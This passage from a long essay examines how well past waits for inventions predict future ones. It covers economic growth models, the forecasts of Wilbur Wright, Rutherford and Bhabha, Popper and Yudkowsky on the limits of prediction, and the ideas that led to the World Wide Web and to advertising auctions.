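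Hanson tested his models by fitting them only to data from before 1900. The simple sum predicted that output would grow 35-fold over the twentieth century, close to the true figure of 37. His preferred formula predicted 22-fold growth, mainly because it placed the industrial transition 40 years later. He concluded that his estimates of dates were less reliable than his estimates of growth rates.

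In Hanson's formula, the economy grows at the average of the old and new rates at the midpoint of a transition. The old rate is close to zero and the new one is about 11% a year, so the world economy should have been growing at around 5.5% a year by 2020. Over the 2010s it grew at between 3 and 4% a year. The 6.3-year doubling time from which Hanson derived the two-week figure therefore looks too short.

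A reader of Hanson's blog objected that a change "within a century or so" is barely a prediction, since most people who hear it will die before they can judge it. Hanson's defence is that his conclusion is modest. In the abstract of the final version, he writes only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time measured in days.

He also points out that a forecast of the industrial revolution would have sounded just as fantastic to a farmer. That is true, but one could defend any fantastic forecast the same way.

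Hanson and Kurzweil disagree about the recent past. Hanson's article says that world growth was fairly steady from 1950 to 2003 and that the data offer little support for a recent acceleration. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* likewise describes growth as roughly constant since 1900. Hanson considers this normal because growth stays steady within a mode. Waits from the past century would then be a fair guide until the jump to the next mode, and useless after it. If Kurzweil is right, we should shorten them a little more every year.

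Holden Karnofsky, in *A note on historical economic growth*, leaves open whether the long record shows separate modes or one continuous acceleration. Curves that assume continuous acceleration have forecast poorly. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted one to world population and found that it reached infinity on 13 November 2026. Taagepera (2013), in *A world population growth model*, reports that a similar curve fitted 1,500 years of population growth up to 1900 and reached infinity around 2000. Population growth slowed instead.

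### A century of progress in ten years

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that once AI can do nearly all the mental work of human researchers, a century of technological progress could take less than ten years.

To show what a century of change in a decade would be like, "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" compresses the events of 1925 to 2025 into the decade after 1925. Astronauts walk on the moon in mid-1929. Physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926, and the first atomic bomb test follows about 200 days later. The Second World War lasts about seven months. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, thought that even a 24-hour limit would have led to a much riskier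 course.

If everything sped up equally, the same history would happen faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the danger is that people would not speed up, and would still need as long as before to think, learn and talk to each other. Many institutions also keep fixed schedules. The US Food and Drug Administration must announce meetings of its advisory committees at least 15 days ahead, and its meeting on the Pfizer COVID vaccine came almost a month after the trial results. Societies also learn by trial and error over whole lifetimes. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest the effect would be the same as if technology had developed at its usual pace since 1925 but everyone had been awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

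MacAskill and Moorhouse agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that institutions change slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to hold back the use of AI, while MacAskill and Moorhouse expect new technologies to arrive before institutions are ready for them. Even if MacAskill and Moorhouse are right, a forecaster should not divide every past wait by ten. The time from an idea to a working machine might shrink that much, but the time people need to adopt the machine would probably shrink less.

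The most important objection is that each researcher now contributes far less to growth than one did in 1930. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, compared the growth of research effort with its results. As MacAskill and Moorhouse summarise the finding, the effective number of researchers has grown about 20-fold since 1930, while the rate of technological progress has stayed roughly constant. The usual explanation is that people find the easy ideas first. The finding is hard to reconcile with the view that progress speeds itself up.

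MacAskill and Moorhouse reply by including the effect in their calculation. They use the formula

growth rate of technology = α × *S*^λ × *A*^(−β)

where *S* is the number of researchers, *A* is the level of technology and α is a constant. Following Bloom and colleagues, they set λ at 0.75, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. They set β at 2.4, so that progress gets harder as technology advances. With 4% more researchers every year, technology improves by 0.75 × 4% ÷ 2.4, or 1.25% a year.

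Sustaining ten times that rate for ten years would take about 620 times the original research effort. Effort must first jump about 21.5-fold, since 21.5 to the power 0.75 is 10. It must then grow by 40% a year to keep up with the increasing difficulty, which multiplies it by another 29 over the decade. MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the requirement to 10,000 times to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. Even in their conservative scenario, AI increases research effort ten-million-fold in the decade after it matches human researchers, so they think a compressed century is more likely than not.

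Falling research productivity therefore means that a compressed century would take far more research effort, but doesn't rule it out. The result depends more on whether an enormous number of extra researchers would be useful. Some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones, and assigning more scientists to a ten-year drug trial won't finish it in a month. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse credit the economist Phil Trammell with an alternative formula in which each tenfold increase in researchers adds the same fixed amount to growth. A ten-million-fold increase then makes progress only about 13 times faster, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. They concede that on this version the case "no longer seems clear". That is a large concession to leave in a footnote, because no one has observed research effort growing on anything like this scale, and we can't tell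 from the historical data which formula would hold.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* makes a related criticism of economic models in which AI replaces all human labour. Whether growth explodes in these models depends on a single exponent. If it is slightly below 1, diminishing returns eventually set in, and if it is above 1, output grows towards infinity. David Roodman, writing for Open Philanthropy, gives the best historical reply to arguments from diminishing returns. He agrees that improving computer chips is getting more expensive, but notes that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation such as the European Enlightenment. He says nobody can be sure this will happen again.

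MacAskill and Moorhouse's compressed decade begins only after AI matches human researchers, which they expect within about twenty years based on trends in computing and AI performance. The compression can't shorten the wait for such an AI, so forecasting its arrival requires other evidence.

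## The view that history gives no dates

A third group doubts that past waits can help predict the next one, whereas people who expect a long wait and people who expect a short one both think they can. They argue that an invention arrives when someone finds the last missing idea or part, and that until then nobody can tell how many are missing or how hard they will be to find. On this view, a forecaster who points to the aeroplane has no better reason to say "fifty years" than "five". The evidence is mainly a few forecasts by leading experts who got the date badly wrong.

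### Forecasts of flight

Wilbur Wright admitted making one of these forecasts when he accepted a gold medal from the Aéro-Club de France in Paris on 5 November 1908. He said that in 1901 he had told his brother Orville that "men would not fly for 50 years". They were flying two years later. In the version of the speech in Aviation Quotations, an online collection, he said the mistake had shocked him so much that he had made no predictions since.

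When Wright made the forecast in 1901, he and his brother had just tested a large glider, and few people understood the problem of flight better. But the evidence for the forecast is the brothers' own recollections, which differ. Mississippi State University's page on the 1901 glider quotes Wilbur as predicting that people would fly one day, but not "within our lifetime". That roughly agrees with fifty years, since he was 34 and Orville was 30. Orville later remembered the figure as a thousand years, and Time has printed that version as fact.

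Wright had not really given up prediction, either. Ten months before the speech, he stood by a forecast in *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, a letter to an engineer who had long encouraged the brothers. The forecast was that anyone else would need at least five years to solve the problem of flight independently. He contrasted it with the predictions of three French enthusiasts, Archdeacon, Santos-Dumont and Ferber, who had said two years earlier that aviators in France would surpass the Wrights within three months. None had done so. But Louis Blériot flew across the English Channel in July 1909, less than four years after the French forecasts. Wright could have replied that Blériot's solution was not independent, because descriptions of the brothers' gliders had reached France years before. Unless that reply holds, Wright had again overestimated how long success would take.

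### Forecasts of atomic power

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, opened a discussion in Leicester on turning one element into another. The next day's Times reported that he called this "a very poor and inefficient way of producing energy" and said that anyone who looked to it for power "was talking moonshine". Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a post on a physics blog, reproduces the passage and defends it. Rutherford was discussing experiments in which John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton fired protons at atoms with a new accelerator. A proton that hit its target could release more energy than it carried, but on average the process used more energy than it produced, and no power station has ever worked that way.

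Accounts of the speech differ on whether he also made a forecast. In one, he limits the remark to the knowledge and equipment of the time. In another, he adds that people would probably never control atomic energy well enough for it to have commercial value. *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), the report in the journal Nature, includes the phrase "the merest moonshine" but also describes the neutron, discovered the year before, as certain to be a powerful research tool. Newspapers simplified the story. The New York Herald Tribune's headline, as Today in Science History records it, began "Atom Powered World Absurd". *Splitting of the Atom* (1933), in the Otago Daily Times, reported that experiments had proved all hope of releasing the energy "to be moonshine".

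The historian John Jenkin has suggested that Rutherford knew neutrons might release the energy, and played down the prospect to delay a terrible weapon. If so, the remark was not an honest forecast and shouldn't count as a failed one. But in 1923, long before anyone had found a neutron, Rutherford expressed similar doubts in an interview reported in the newspaper article *The Power of the Atom*, so he may simply have believed what he said.

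In London, Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had recently fled Germany, read about the speech and was annoyed. While crossing a street he realised that if some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, a large enough mass of it could sustain a chain reaction. The American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* dates the idea to 12 September, the day after Rutherford spoke, though historians dispute the exact timing. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago ran the first reactor on 2 December 1942. Kumar (2011), in *The man who went nuclear*, dates the first atomic bomb test to 16 July 1945 and the first nuclear electricity for a public grid to June 1954.

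In a post on his blog, Restricted Data, the historian Alex Wellerstein examines what Szilard had foreseen. When Szilard applied for a patent in June 1934, he knew of no element that would behave as he needed. His main example passed neutrons back and forth between carbon and beryllium, and relied on a double neutron that nobody had observed. Even if it had worked, each reaction would have set off only one more, so the output could not have grown. He also suggested that beryllium might turn one neutron into two, which would have allowed rapid growth, but that reaction absorbs energy. Wellerstein thinks it would have been reasonable to dismiss the patent at the time. The reaction Szilard needed was fission, the splitting of a heavy nucleus, which chemists in Berlin discovered in late 1938. He was then unusually well prepared to see what it meant.

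H. G. Wells described atomic power and atomic bombs in his novel *The World Set Free* (1914) but gave no workable mechanism, so the foresight lag for nuclear energy depends on what counts as a clear description.

| Counting from | Years to first reactor | Years to first bomb | Years to grid electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wells's novel, 1914 | 28 | 31 | 40 |
| Szilard's idea, September 1933 | 9 | 12 | 21 |
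| Publication of the discovery of fission, January 1939 | 4 | 7 | 15 |

The best-known forecasts for fusion, which releases energy by joining light nuclei, were too optimistic. In August 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, presiding over a United Nations conference on atomic energy in Geneva, predicted that scientists would find a way to control fusion within two decades. In January 1958 Cockcroft, by then head of Britain's atomic research laboratory, said he was 90% certain that a machine called ZETA had produced fusion. His colleagues withdrew the claim within months. More than seventy years after Bhabha's forecast, no fusion plant supplies a public grid.

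Physicists in 1955 knew far more about fusion than Szilard had known about fission in 1933. They had the right fuel and the right reaction, and bombs had already shown that it released energy. They did not know how hard it would be to hold the hot gas steady. Szilard did not yet have a reaction that would work, which looked like a much more basic gap, but chemists who were not looking for one found it within about five years. A forecaster who judged the two projects by how much was already known would have wrongly expected fusion to succeed first.

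### Popper's argument that knowledge is unpredictable

The philosopher Karl Popper gave a general reason to expect such failures. He was attacking what he called historicism, the belief that history follows laws that let us predict its course. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the core of his argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
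2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

Few people would dispute the first premise. Popper's short defence of the second is that we cannot know today what we will discover only tomorrow, because if we knew it, we would already have discovered it. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre later illustrated this with someone in the Stone Age who predicts the invention of the wheel. To explain the prediction, the person has to describe a wheel, and by then has invented it. Popper also claimed to have a stricter proof that no predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods.

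If Popper's argument works, it rules out predicting the content of a discovery, which is a different task from predicting its date. An insurer can estimate how many customers will die next year without knowing what each will die of, and someone can give a 30% chance that doctors will cure a certain disease by 2040 without knowing the cure. The forecaster only has to describe what the discovery would do. In 1933 Szilard described an element by its behaviour without knowing which element it was, and he could have put a probability on finding it by 1945 without contradicting himself. Popper himself said that his argument did not rule out every kind of social prediction, and that economists, for example, could still predict what would happen under stated conditions.

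The argument still makes such probabilities harder to justify. The insurer has records of millions of deaths, while someone forecasting a single invention has a few loosely similar cases. The forecaster also doesn't know how many discoveries are still needed. In 1933 no one could have listed fission among the remaining steps, and a list without it would have given a misleading date. This is a good reason to spread a forecast over many decades, but not to refuse to make one. A government that puts off preparing until next decade is relying on a rough probability, even if no one writes it down.

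Fisher and Severini report that the systems theorist Graeme Snooks repeated Popper's charge in the debate about accelerating change, accusing Kurzweil and others of unscientific historicism. But Snooks proposed replacing their accounts with a more dynamic model of human and cosmic history, which Popper would presumably have rejected too.

### Yudkowsky's argument that no alarm will sound

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses the stories of Wright and Fermi to argue about artificial general intelligence in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017). He starts from a 1960s psychology experiment in which smoke entered a room where people were filling in forms. Most people who were alone reported the smoke, but only one in ten did when two actors in the room ignored it. Yudkowsky concludes that a fire alarm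 is useful mainly because it makes leaving socially acceptable. He thinks no event will do the same for advanced AI, so people waiting for general agreement that it is close will wait too long.

His historical premise is that important technologies often still seem decades away five years before they arrive, even to the scientists building them. One reason is that progress depends on what the best-informed people know, and most observers know less. Another is that researchers judge how hard a problem is by trying it with today's tools, while whoever solves it will have better ones. So a technology may seem far off about as often when it is near as when it is far off. If so, we can infer almost nothing from that impression.

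The strength of this argument depends on how common the impression is in each situation. Suppose, for illustration, that experts feel a technology is decades away in 95% of cases when it is, and in 60% of cases when it is only five years away. Their feeling should then raise the odds of the longer wait by a factor of about 1.6, which makes it weak evidence. To show that the feeling is worthless as evidence, Yudkowsky would need the two percentages to be nearly equal, and a few anecdotes can't establish that.

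Yudkowsky says it is hard to guess how many insights are still missing or how long they will take to find, and he does not claim that history shows AI to be near. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quoted his practical conclusion from this uncertainty, which is that people can "either act despite that, or not act", and those who don't will on average act only once it is essentially over. This follows only if early preparation is useful and takes fairly few resources, and the history of forecasting cannot settle whether that is so.

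Yudkowsky's example of Fermi is weaker than it looks. In Yudkowsky's telling, Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he produced one. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, recounts the conversation behind this figure. When the physicist Isidor Rabi asked Fermi about Szilard's idea, Fermi replied "Nuts!" Rabi pressed him, and Fermi said he meant a remote possibility, which he then put at 10%. Rabi did not think 10% was remote. About one in ten of the things a good forecaster calls 10% likely will happen, so one such event doesn't show that Fermi judged badly. A 10% chance was also high enough to justify preparing, which is what Yudkowsky wants from a forecast.

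AI has its own history of forecasts that were too early. In a thread on the discussion site MetaFilter, also titled *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), one reader objected that AI had been "ten years away" for longer than the reader had been alive. These forecasts undermine any suggestion that technologies usually arrive sooner than experts expect, but they support the view that experts are unreliable judges of how far away a technology is. A critic who uses them to show that AI is still far away is making the same kind of inference as someone who concludes from past surprises that it is near.

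### Disagreement about how much history to use

People who accept that history contains useful information still have to decide how much of it to use. Fisher and Severini, political scientists at Georgetown University, argue that this is one of three assumptions behind most disputes about whether AI will transform society. The other two are whether intelligence can exist outside biology, and whether technological progress will speed up, hold steady or stagnate. They think technical knowledge of today's AI cannot settle any of the three. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, similarly attributes disagreement about whether AI will turn out well or badly to temperament, and says he is "mildly depressed" himself.

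Fisher and Severini divide the debate into "transformationalists", who think AI will profoundly change society, and "skeptics", who doubt it. Strong transformationalists consider that effect inevitable, and weak ones consider it only likely. Weak skeptics also try to predict long-term change but dispute its rate or the models used. Strong skeptics think such long-range predictions are either meaningless or less worthwhile than shorter ones. The two sides often consider different time spans. Kurzweil starts his curve at the Big Bang, while the economist Daron Acemoglu limited his forecast of AI's economic effects to ten years and distrusts anything longer. Fisher and Severini say that researchers who study the longest spans have no agreed method for testing their claims, which is partly why arguments such as the one between Kurzweil and Modis are never settled. They also blame historians and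 social scientists for mostly ignoring the subject.

Surveys of experts don't remove these assumptions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom rejected Kurzweil's argument in *Superintelligence* (2014) and relied on surveys of researchers instead. Fisher and Severini reply that many of those researchers had probably already absorbed ideas like Kurzweil's. In the survey they examine, only 31% of those invited responded, and about 68% of the respondents came from conferences that the pollsters organised.

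They conclude that transformationalists have a heavy burden of proof, because they must defend a position on all three questions. That is fair to someone who calls the transformation inevitable, but less fair to someone who gives it a one-in-five chance within twenty years and so needs only to find each assumption plausible. A sceptic who insists that it will take at least fifty years must defend some assumptions too. The time frames also differ in how easily we can test claims about them, since we can check a ten-year forecast after ten years but cannot repeat the history of the universe.

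Fisher and Severini add that belief in a technology can help bring it about, because companies and governments that think it inevitable will race to be first. Something like this happened with the atomic bomb. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, which Szilard had conceived, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build one, and the United States eventually built its own. When a forecast can change how much people spend on a technology, the technology's arrival date depends partly on whether they believe the forecast, and past waits don't show whether they will.

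### Whether the famous errors are typical

The main objection to this view is that people remember these forecasts because they were so wrong. Collections of quotations rarely include an engineer who correctly predicted a wait of twenty years. *A Legacy of Greatness*, from the US Federal Aviation Administration, quotes the Washington Post as declaring in 1897, "It is a fact that man can't fly." A newspaper's cautious prediction of flight within ten years would have been less worth quoting. Retelling can also exaggerate an error, as when Wright's forecast of fifty years was repeated as a thousand.

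People remember striking successes for the same reason. Wells's novel dates the key discovery in atomic energy to 1933 and the first industrial atomic power to 1953, and the first nuclear plant to supply a grid opened in 1954. This doesn't show that novelists can date inventions. If we discount Wells's prediction as a lucky guess among many forgotten ones, we should accept that Wright's failed prediction may be just as unrepresentative.

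Defenders of the view can reply that they need to show only that an expert working on a problem can misjudge by decades how close the solution is, and one well-documented case is enough for that. Bhabha's forecast and Wright's are two such cases. Their errors run in opposite directions, so a forecaster can't correct for them by always moving the date earlier or later.

This reply works against anyone who offers a precise date based on expertise alone. It doesn't support Yudkowsky's "very often", which is a claim about frequency. Testing that claim requires collecting forecasts regardless of how they turned out and scoring them all, as several researchers have tried to do. The stories also don't show that experts' forecasts contain no information. A forecaster whose dates are usually wrong by ten or twenty years could still be useful to someone deciding whether to prepare for a technology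 this decade or next century.

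## The web and the economic ideas that came before it

The arrival of the World Wide Web is fairly easy to date. Tim Berners-Lee, a British computer scientist at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, had a browser working on Christmas Day 1990, according to *Weaving the Web*, a set of notes on his memoir at jzhao.xyz. Elon University says he released the web for initial use in 1991. But the story could reasonably begin in 1945, 1960, 1965, 1980 or 1989, so the wait could be anything from 45 years to less than two.

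People usually trace the web to earlier ideas about linking documents. Some of the people who anticipated it were just as interested in an economic idea, that prices let people who know different things work together without anyone in charge. An essay on each idea appeared in 1945, and a small group in California tried to combine them in the 1980s. The web that spread in the 1990s had links but no prices until companies began to auction the advertising space next to search results.

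### Two essays from 1945

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued against central planning. He wrote that running an economy would be a problem of pure logic if one planner knew all the relevant facts, but nobody does. A shipper knows which steamers will sail half empty, and a factory manager knows which machine is idle. This knowledge is local and soon out of date, and statisticians cannot pass it on because they must lump together things that differ in place and quality.

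Hayek used tin to show how prices solve the problem. If a source of supply fails, or someone finds a profitable new use for the metal, tin becomes more expensive and its users try to use less. Some of them switch to substitutes, which makes those scarcer, so the users of the substitutes economise too. Tens of thousands of people end up using less tin. Hardly any of them know why, and it doesn't matter to them whether supply fell or demand rose. Hayek compared prices to "a system of telecommunications" that lets a producer watch a few pointers instead of the whole economy. He added that people had stumbled on this system and learned to use it without understanding it.

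Vannevar Bush, an engineer who had coordinated some 6,000 American scientists during the Second World War, complained in *As We May Think* (July 1945) that scientists were publishing far more than anyone could find. Libraries filed each item in one place under cumbersome rules, whereas the mind moves from one thing to another by association. Bush proposed a desk called the memex that would store a person's books and letters on microfilm and link them by association.

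A user would link two items by bringing them up side by side and pressing a key, and the machine would mark each with a code for the other. A button under either item would then call up the other. Bush imagined a researcher studying why the short Turkish bow was apparently superior to the English longbow in the Crusades. The researcher links an encyclopedia article to a passage in a history, then branches off into textbooks on elasticity. Years later, he can photograph the whole trail and give it to a friend for the friend's own memex.

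Bush also argued that sound inventions fail when they take too much labour or money to build and maintain. Leibniz built a calculating machine with most of the essential features of a modern one, but making it took more labour than it could save. Babbage's idea for a larger machine was "sound enough", but construction and upkeep cost too much for him to produce it. A Pharaoh with complete plans for a car would have strained his kingdom's resources to make one, and it would have broken down on its first trip to Giza. By 1945 factories were making radio valves by the hundred million at thirty cents each, though a single valve would once have taken a master craftsman months.

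Crawford later counted a wait as starting only once an invention could be produced affordably and met his other conditions. About 110 years passed between Babbage's designs of the 1830s and the electronic computers of the 1940s, but on Bush's account much of that was a wait for cheap, reliable parts. Bush also thought demand mattered. Businesses wanted adding machines, so these came as soon as factories could mass-produce them, while machines for advanced mathematics had few buyers and developed slowly.

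Bush gave no date for the memex. He preferred to extend existing techniques because he regarded a prophecy based on the unknown as "only a doubly involved guess". This caution may be why he described the use of linked documents well but the machinery badly, expecting it to rely on microfilm and photocells. He mentioned operating the desk from a distance only in passing. His essay is therefore only partly a first description of the web.

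### Hypertext before the web

The American engineer Doug Engelbart built a working system of linked documents in the 1960s and demonstrated it in public in 1968. *A Little History of the World Wide Web*, from W3C, the body that maintains the web's standards, credits him with a prototype that handled hypertext (text that readers can move through by following links), editing and email, and with inventing the mouse to operate it. If the memex was essentially a machine for following links through text, its first working version came 23 years after Bush's essay, not 45.

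The word "hypertext" comes from Ted Nelson, who spent decades on a project called Xanadu. He planned a worldwide library in which every quotation would stay connected to its source, readers could see a link from either end, and authors would earn a small payment whenever someone read their work. Most accounts say Nelson started in 1960. A personal web page that borrows the title of Bush's essay, *As We May Think* (2019), gives 1963. W3C dates the word to a conference paper of 1965, while Berners-Lee put it in the 1950s. People who knew the field well could therefore disagree by a decade about an event within living memory.

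Xanadu had still not produced a public service when the web appeared. Other firms sold hypertext in the meantime. According to Two-Bit History (2018), a blog on the history of computing, a firm would convert a complicated manual into hypertext and ship it on a floppy disk, but the reader could follow links only to material on that disk. Nelson and others were trying to make links work across a network, but were making little progress.

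### Markets for computing and information

Some of the people around Xanadu had read Hayek and thought his argument applied to computers. A large network has no central operator who knows how urgent every job is, just as an economy has no planner who knows about every idle machine. In *Markets and Computation* (1988), Mark Miller and Eric Drexler proposed that programs should buy processing time, storage and other services from each other. The person who started a job would ultimately pay for everything it used. They named this "agoric" computing, after the *agora*, the Greek marketplace.

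A companion paper, *Incentive Engineering* (1988), applies the idea to two routine tasks. A computer can auction processor time, so that a program with an urgent job outbids one that can wait. It can also charge rent for storage, which helps with an awkward problem in programming. Two pieces of data on different owners' machines may refer to each other even though nobody uses either. Each machine keeps its piece because the other piece refers to it. If both pieces have to pay rent and no user is paying for them, both run out of money and the machines can reclaim the space.

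CommerceNet notes that a survey traces this idea to Ivan Sutherland, a computer scientist who auctioned slots on a shared computer in 1968. A simple version was therefore working twenty years before Miller and Drexler set out the general theory, so the foresight lag measured from their paper would be negative.

Don Lavoie, an economist at George Mason University and a former programmer, visited Xanadu with Howard Baetjer and William Tulloh, and they described what they saw in a 1990 essay, "High-Tech Hayekians". Thirty years later, the economist Tyler Cowen reprinted parts of it in *The Agorics era at Mercatus and GMU*, on his blog Marginal Revolution. In the essay's example, a Professor Mistaken publishes a persuasive but wrong article, and a Professor Clearsighted refutes it. On paper, Mistaken's readers may never learn of the refutation, because references only point back to older work.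 In Xanadu, Clearsighted could attach her reply to the original, where every reader would see it. Lavoie and his colleagues expected crackpots to attach replies too, but they thought a publication fee would discourage some of them and readers would filter out the rest by reputation.

The entrepreneur Phil Salin, another reader of Hayek, wanted a market in information itself. Autodesk, which makes design software, invested in his company, the American Information Exchange (AMIX), in June 1988. The following year, Autodesk's co-founder explained the idea to doubtful colleagues in *Understanding AMIX* (Walker, 1989). He wrote that people had created markets in wheat, then in shares, then in options on shares, but not in information. He did not think the lack of visible demand meant much, because the market for perfect copies on plain paper in under a minute had been "effectively zero" the year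 before anybody realised that a machine could make them.

*AMIX Introduction* (Whitaker and Salvio, 1992) describes how the service worked. Anyone could list a document for between $1 and $500, or negotiate a consulting contract for up to $2,000. The buyer could pay on agreement, on delivery, or after evaluating the work, and AMIX transferred the money and settled disputes. Sellers paid AMIX 40% of the first $50 of each sale and lower rates on the rest, which came to $20 on a $50 report and $92.50 on a $500 one. Joining cost $50, and customers also paid $3 an hour to connect and $1 for every 100 kilobytes they transferred, which took about seven minutes with a modem of the recommended speed.

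AMIX began pilot operation on 2 January 1992, according to Fourmilab, Walker's website. Salin had died the month before. In August, Autodesk announced that it was giving up its shares in AMIX and Xanadu to concentrate on design software, according to its *Farewell, Xanadu* (1992). The same day AMIX (1992), whose first marketplace was open to the public, described itself as "ready to stand on our own", but it soon cut staff and later closed.

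### Berners-Lee's proposal

By then the web had been running for more than a year. In 1980 Berners-Lee had written a program that stored linked notes to keep track of people and software at CERN. Berners-Lee (1999) recalls in *Weaving The Web* that he named it Enquire after *Enquire Within upon Everything*, a Victorian advice book he had noticed as a child.

In March 1989, *Information Management* (Berners-Lee, 1989) proposed a larger system, a web of linked notes that people could read from any type of computer on the network. CERN employed thousands of people, many of whom stayed for about two years and took knowledge of how things worked with them when they left. Often someone had written the information down, but nobody could find it. Berners-Lee's manager, Mike Sendall, wrote "Vague but exciting" on the document, which CERN has kept.

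Berners-Lee said he made the web by combining things that already existed. In an interview reproduced on the 2019 page *As We May Think*, he lists hypertext, the internet and text in several fonts, and says "I just had to put them together". Time considers this one of the proposal's strengths, because he was asking CERN to combine things his colleagues already understood.

If the parts already existed, the web has a feasibility gap as well as a foresight lag. W3C dates TCP/IP, the set of rules that lets different networks exchange data, to 1978, which gives a gap of 12 years to 1990. But the American research network that grew into the internet did not switch to TCP/IP until 1983, which gives a gap of seven years. The gap is shorter still if the web also needed cheap computers with good screens.

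### Vickrey and the price of an advertisement

Prices eventually came to the web through advertising, and the economist William Vickrey had worked out much of the relevant theory long before. In "Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders" (1961), he studied a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. He showed that each bidder does best by bidding what the item is worth to them.

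If a painting is worth $100 to you and the highest rival bid is $90, you pay $90 whether you bid $95 or $1,000. Bidding less than $100 therefore gains you nothing, and if you bid below $90 you lose a painting you wanted at that price. Bidding more than $100 changes the result only if the highest rival bid falls between $100 and your own, and then you win but pay more than the painting is worth to you. So you can bid $100 without guessing what anyone else will bid, whereas in an ordinary sealed auction, where winners pay their own bids, your best bid depends largely on that guess.

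The search company GoTo began selling places in its results in 1998. Advertisers bid for each click and paid what they had bid, so they kept lowering their bids to just above the next one down, then raising them when a rival overtook them. In 2002 Google adopted a rule closer to Vickrey's for its main advertising auction. Each advertiser paid only the minimum needed to stay above the one below, adjusted for how often people clicked on each advertisement.

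Google used an auction rule that resembled Vickrey's, but his result doesn't fully carry over. Honest bidding isn't always best when a results page has several places to sell. Suppose the top place brings 100 clicks a day and the next one 90, and three advertisers value a click at $5, $4 and $1. If all three bid honestly, the one who values a click at $5 gets the top place, pays $4 a click and makes a daily profit of $100. If she bids $3 instead, she gets the second place, pays $1 a click and makes $360.

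Even so, the auction has a lot in common with Hayek's tin market. Only the plumber who is bidding knows how much a new customer is worth to her this week, but her bid conveys enough of that for Google to place the advertisement without anyone there having to know the amount.

### Three senses of "came before"

Each interval below could reasonably be used to measure how long one of these ideas took. The last line uses Amazon's auctions of spare computing capacity, which began in December 2009, as a commercial counterpart to agoric computing.

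| From | To | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Bush's essay, 1945 | First web browser, 1990 | 45 |
| Bush's essay, 1945 | Engelbart's demonstration, 1968 | 23 |
| Nelson begins Xanadu, 1960 | First web browser, 1990 | 30 |
| Nelson publishes the word "hypertext", 1965 | First web browser, 1990 | 25 |
| Enquire, 1980 | First web browser, 1990 | 10 |
| Berners-Lee's proposal, March 1989 | First web browser, December 1990 | under 2 |
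| Hayek's essay, 1945 | AMIX pilot, 1992 | 47 |
| Autodesk invests in AMIX, June 1988 | AMIX pilot, January 1992 | under 4 |
| Vickrey's paper, 1961 | Google's advertising auction, 2002 | 41 |
| *Markets and Computation*, 1988 | Amazon's auctions of computing capacity, 2009 | 21 |

The figures differ so much partly because "came before" can mean describing a principle the later technology used, designing a system of that kind, or predicting that one would arrive.

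Hayek and Vickrey described principles without computer networks in mind, and nobody who read them in 1961 could have started building a search engine. Counting a technology's development time from a principle also has no natural starting point, because there is usually an older version, and anyone who wants to show that a technology took a century can probably find a principle that old. Hayek credits Ludwig von Mises with arguing 25 years earlier that an economy with so much division of labour could not do without prices. Stamp dealers were running second-price auctions by post in the 1890s, decades before Vickrey analysed them.

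Bush, Engelbart, Nelson, Miller and Drexler, Salin, and Berners-Lee all designed systems. The foresight lag should be measured from a design, but designs differ in how much they leave out. Bush specified which lever would turn the pages but ignored, as he admitted, "technical difficulties of all sorts". Nelson worked on many of those difficulties for years. Berners-Lee could start programming from his proposal with little further design, which is the main reason his lag is so short. More complete designs have shorter lags, so anyone comparing the lags of two technologies also has to compare how complete their first descriptions were.

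Hardly anyone predicted when the web would arrive. Walker wrote in his memo on AMIX that an efficient market in information would "inevitably emerge", but he gave no date, so the passage of time could not refute him. Berners-Lee thought there might be many commercial solutions to CERN's problem in ten years and offered his own for use in the meantime, but by 1999 it had become the solution. The best dated forecast also came from Walker, who announced in 1988 that Xanadu would be a product by 1989 and would begin to change the world by 1995. Xanadu missed the first date and never had that effect, but the forecast was right if it is read as being about worldwide hypertext in general, which was changing the world by 1995.

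### Which ideas led to the web

Some of the forerunners drew on earlier ones, though listing them by date can make it look as if each learned from the last. While preparing a report on his research, Engelbart wrote to Bush for permission to quote his essay and described his earlier encounters with it, according to the Doug Engelbart Institute's *Video Archives*. Nelson says that the same essay and Coleridge's poem "Kubla Khan" inspired his idea of hypertext, Linux Today reports. Miller, Drexler and Lavoie all drew on Hayek.

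The connection from Nelson to Berners-Lee is weaker. Berners-Lee says in the proposal that when he made Enquire, his first small system of linked notes, he didn't know the idea had a name. By 1989 he knew Nelson's work and cited it, noting that few products had seriously pursued the plan to link different databases. So Nelson may have influenced the proposal, but he can't have been the source of Enquire. Few of the programmers who wrote code for the early web had heard of Nelson, according to a passage from the magazine Wired quoted in Marginal Revolution's *My ‘Misspent’ Youth*.

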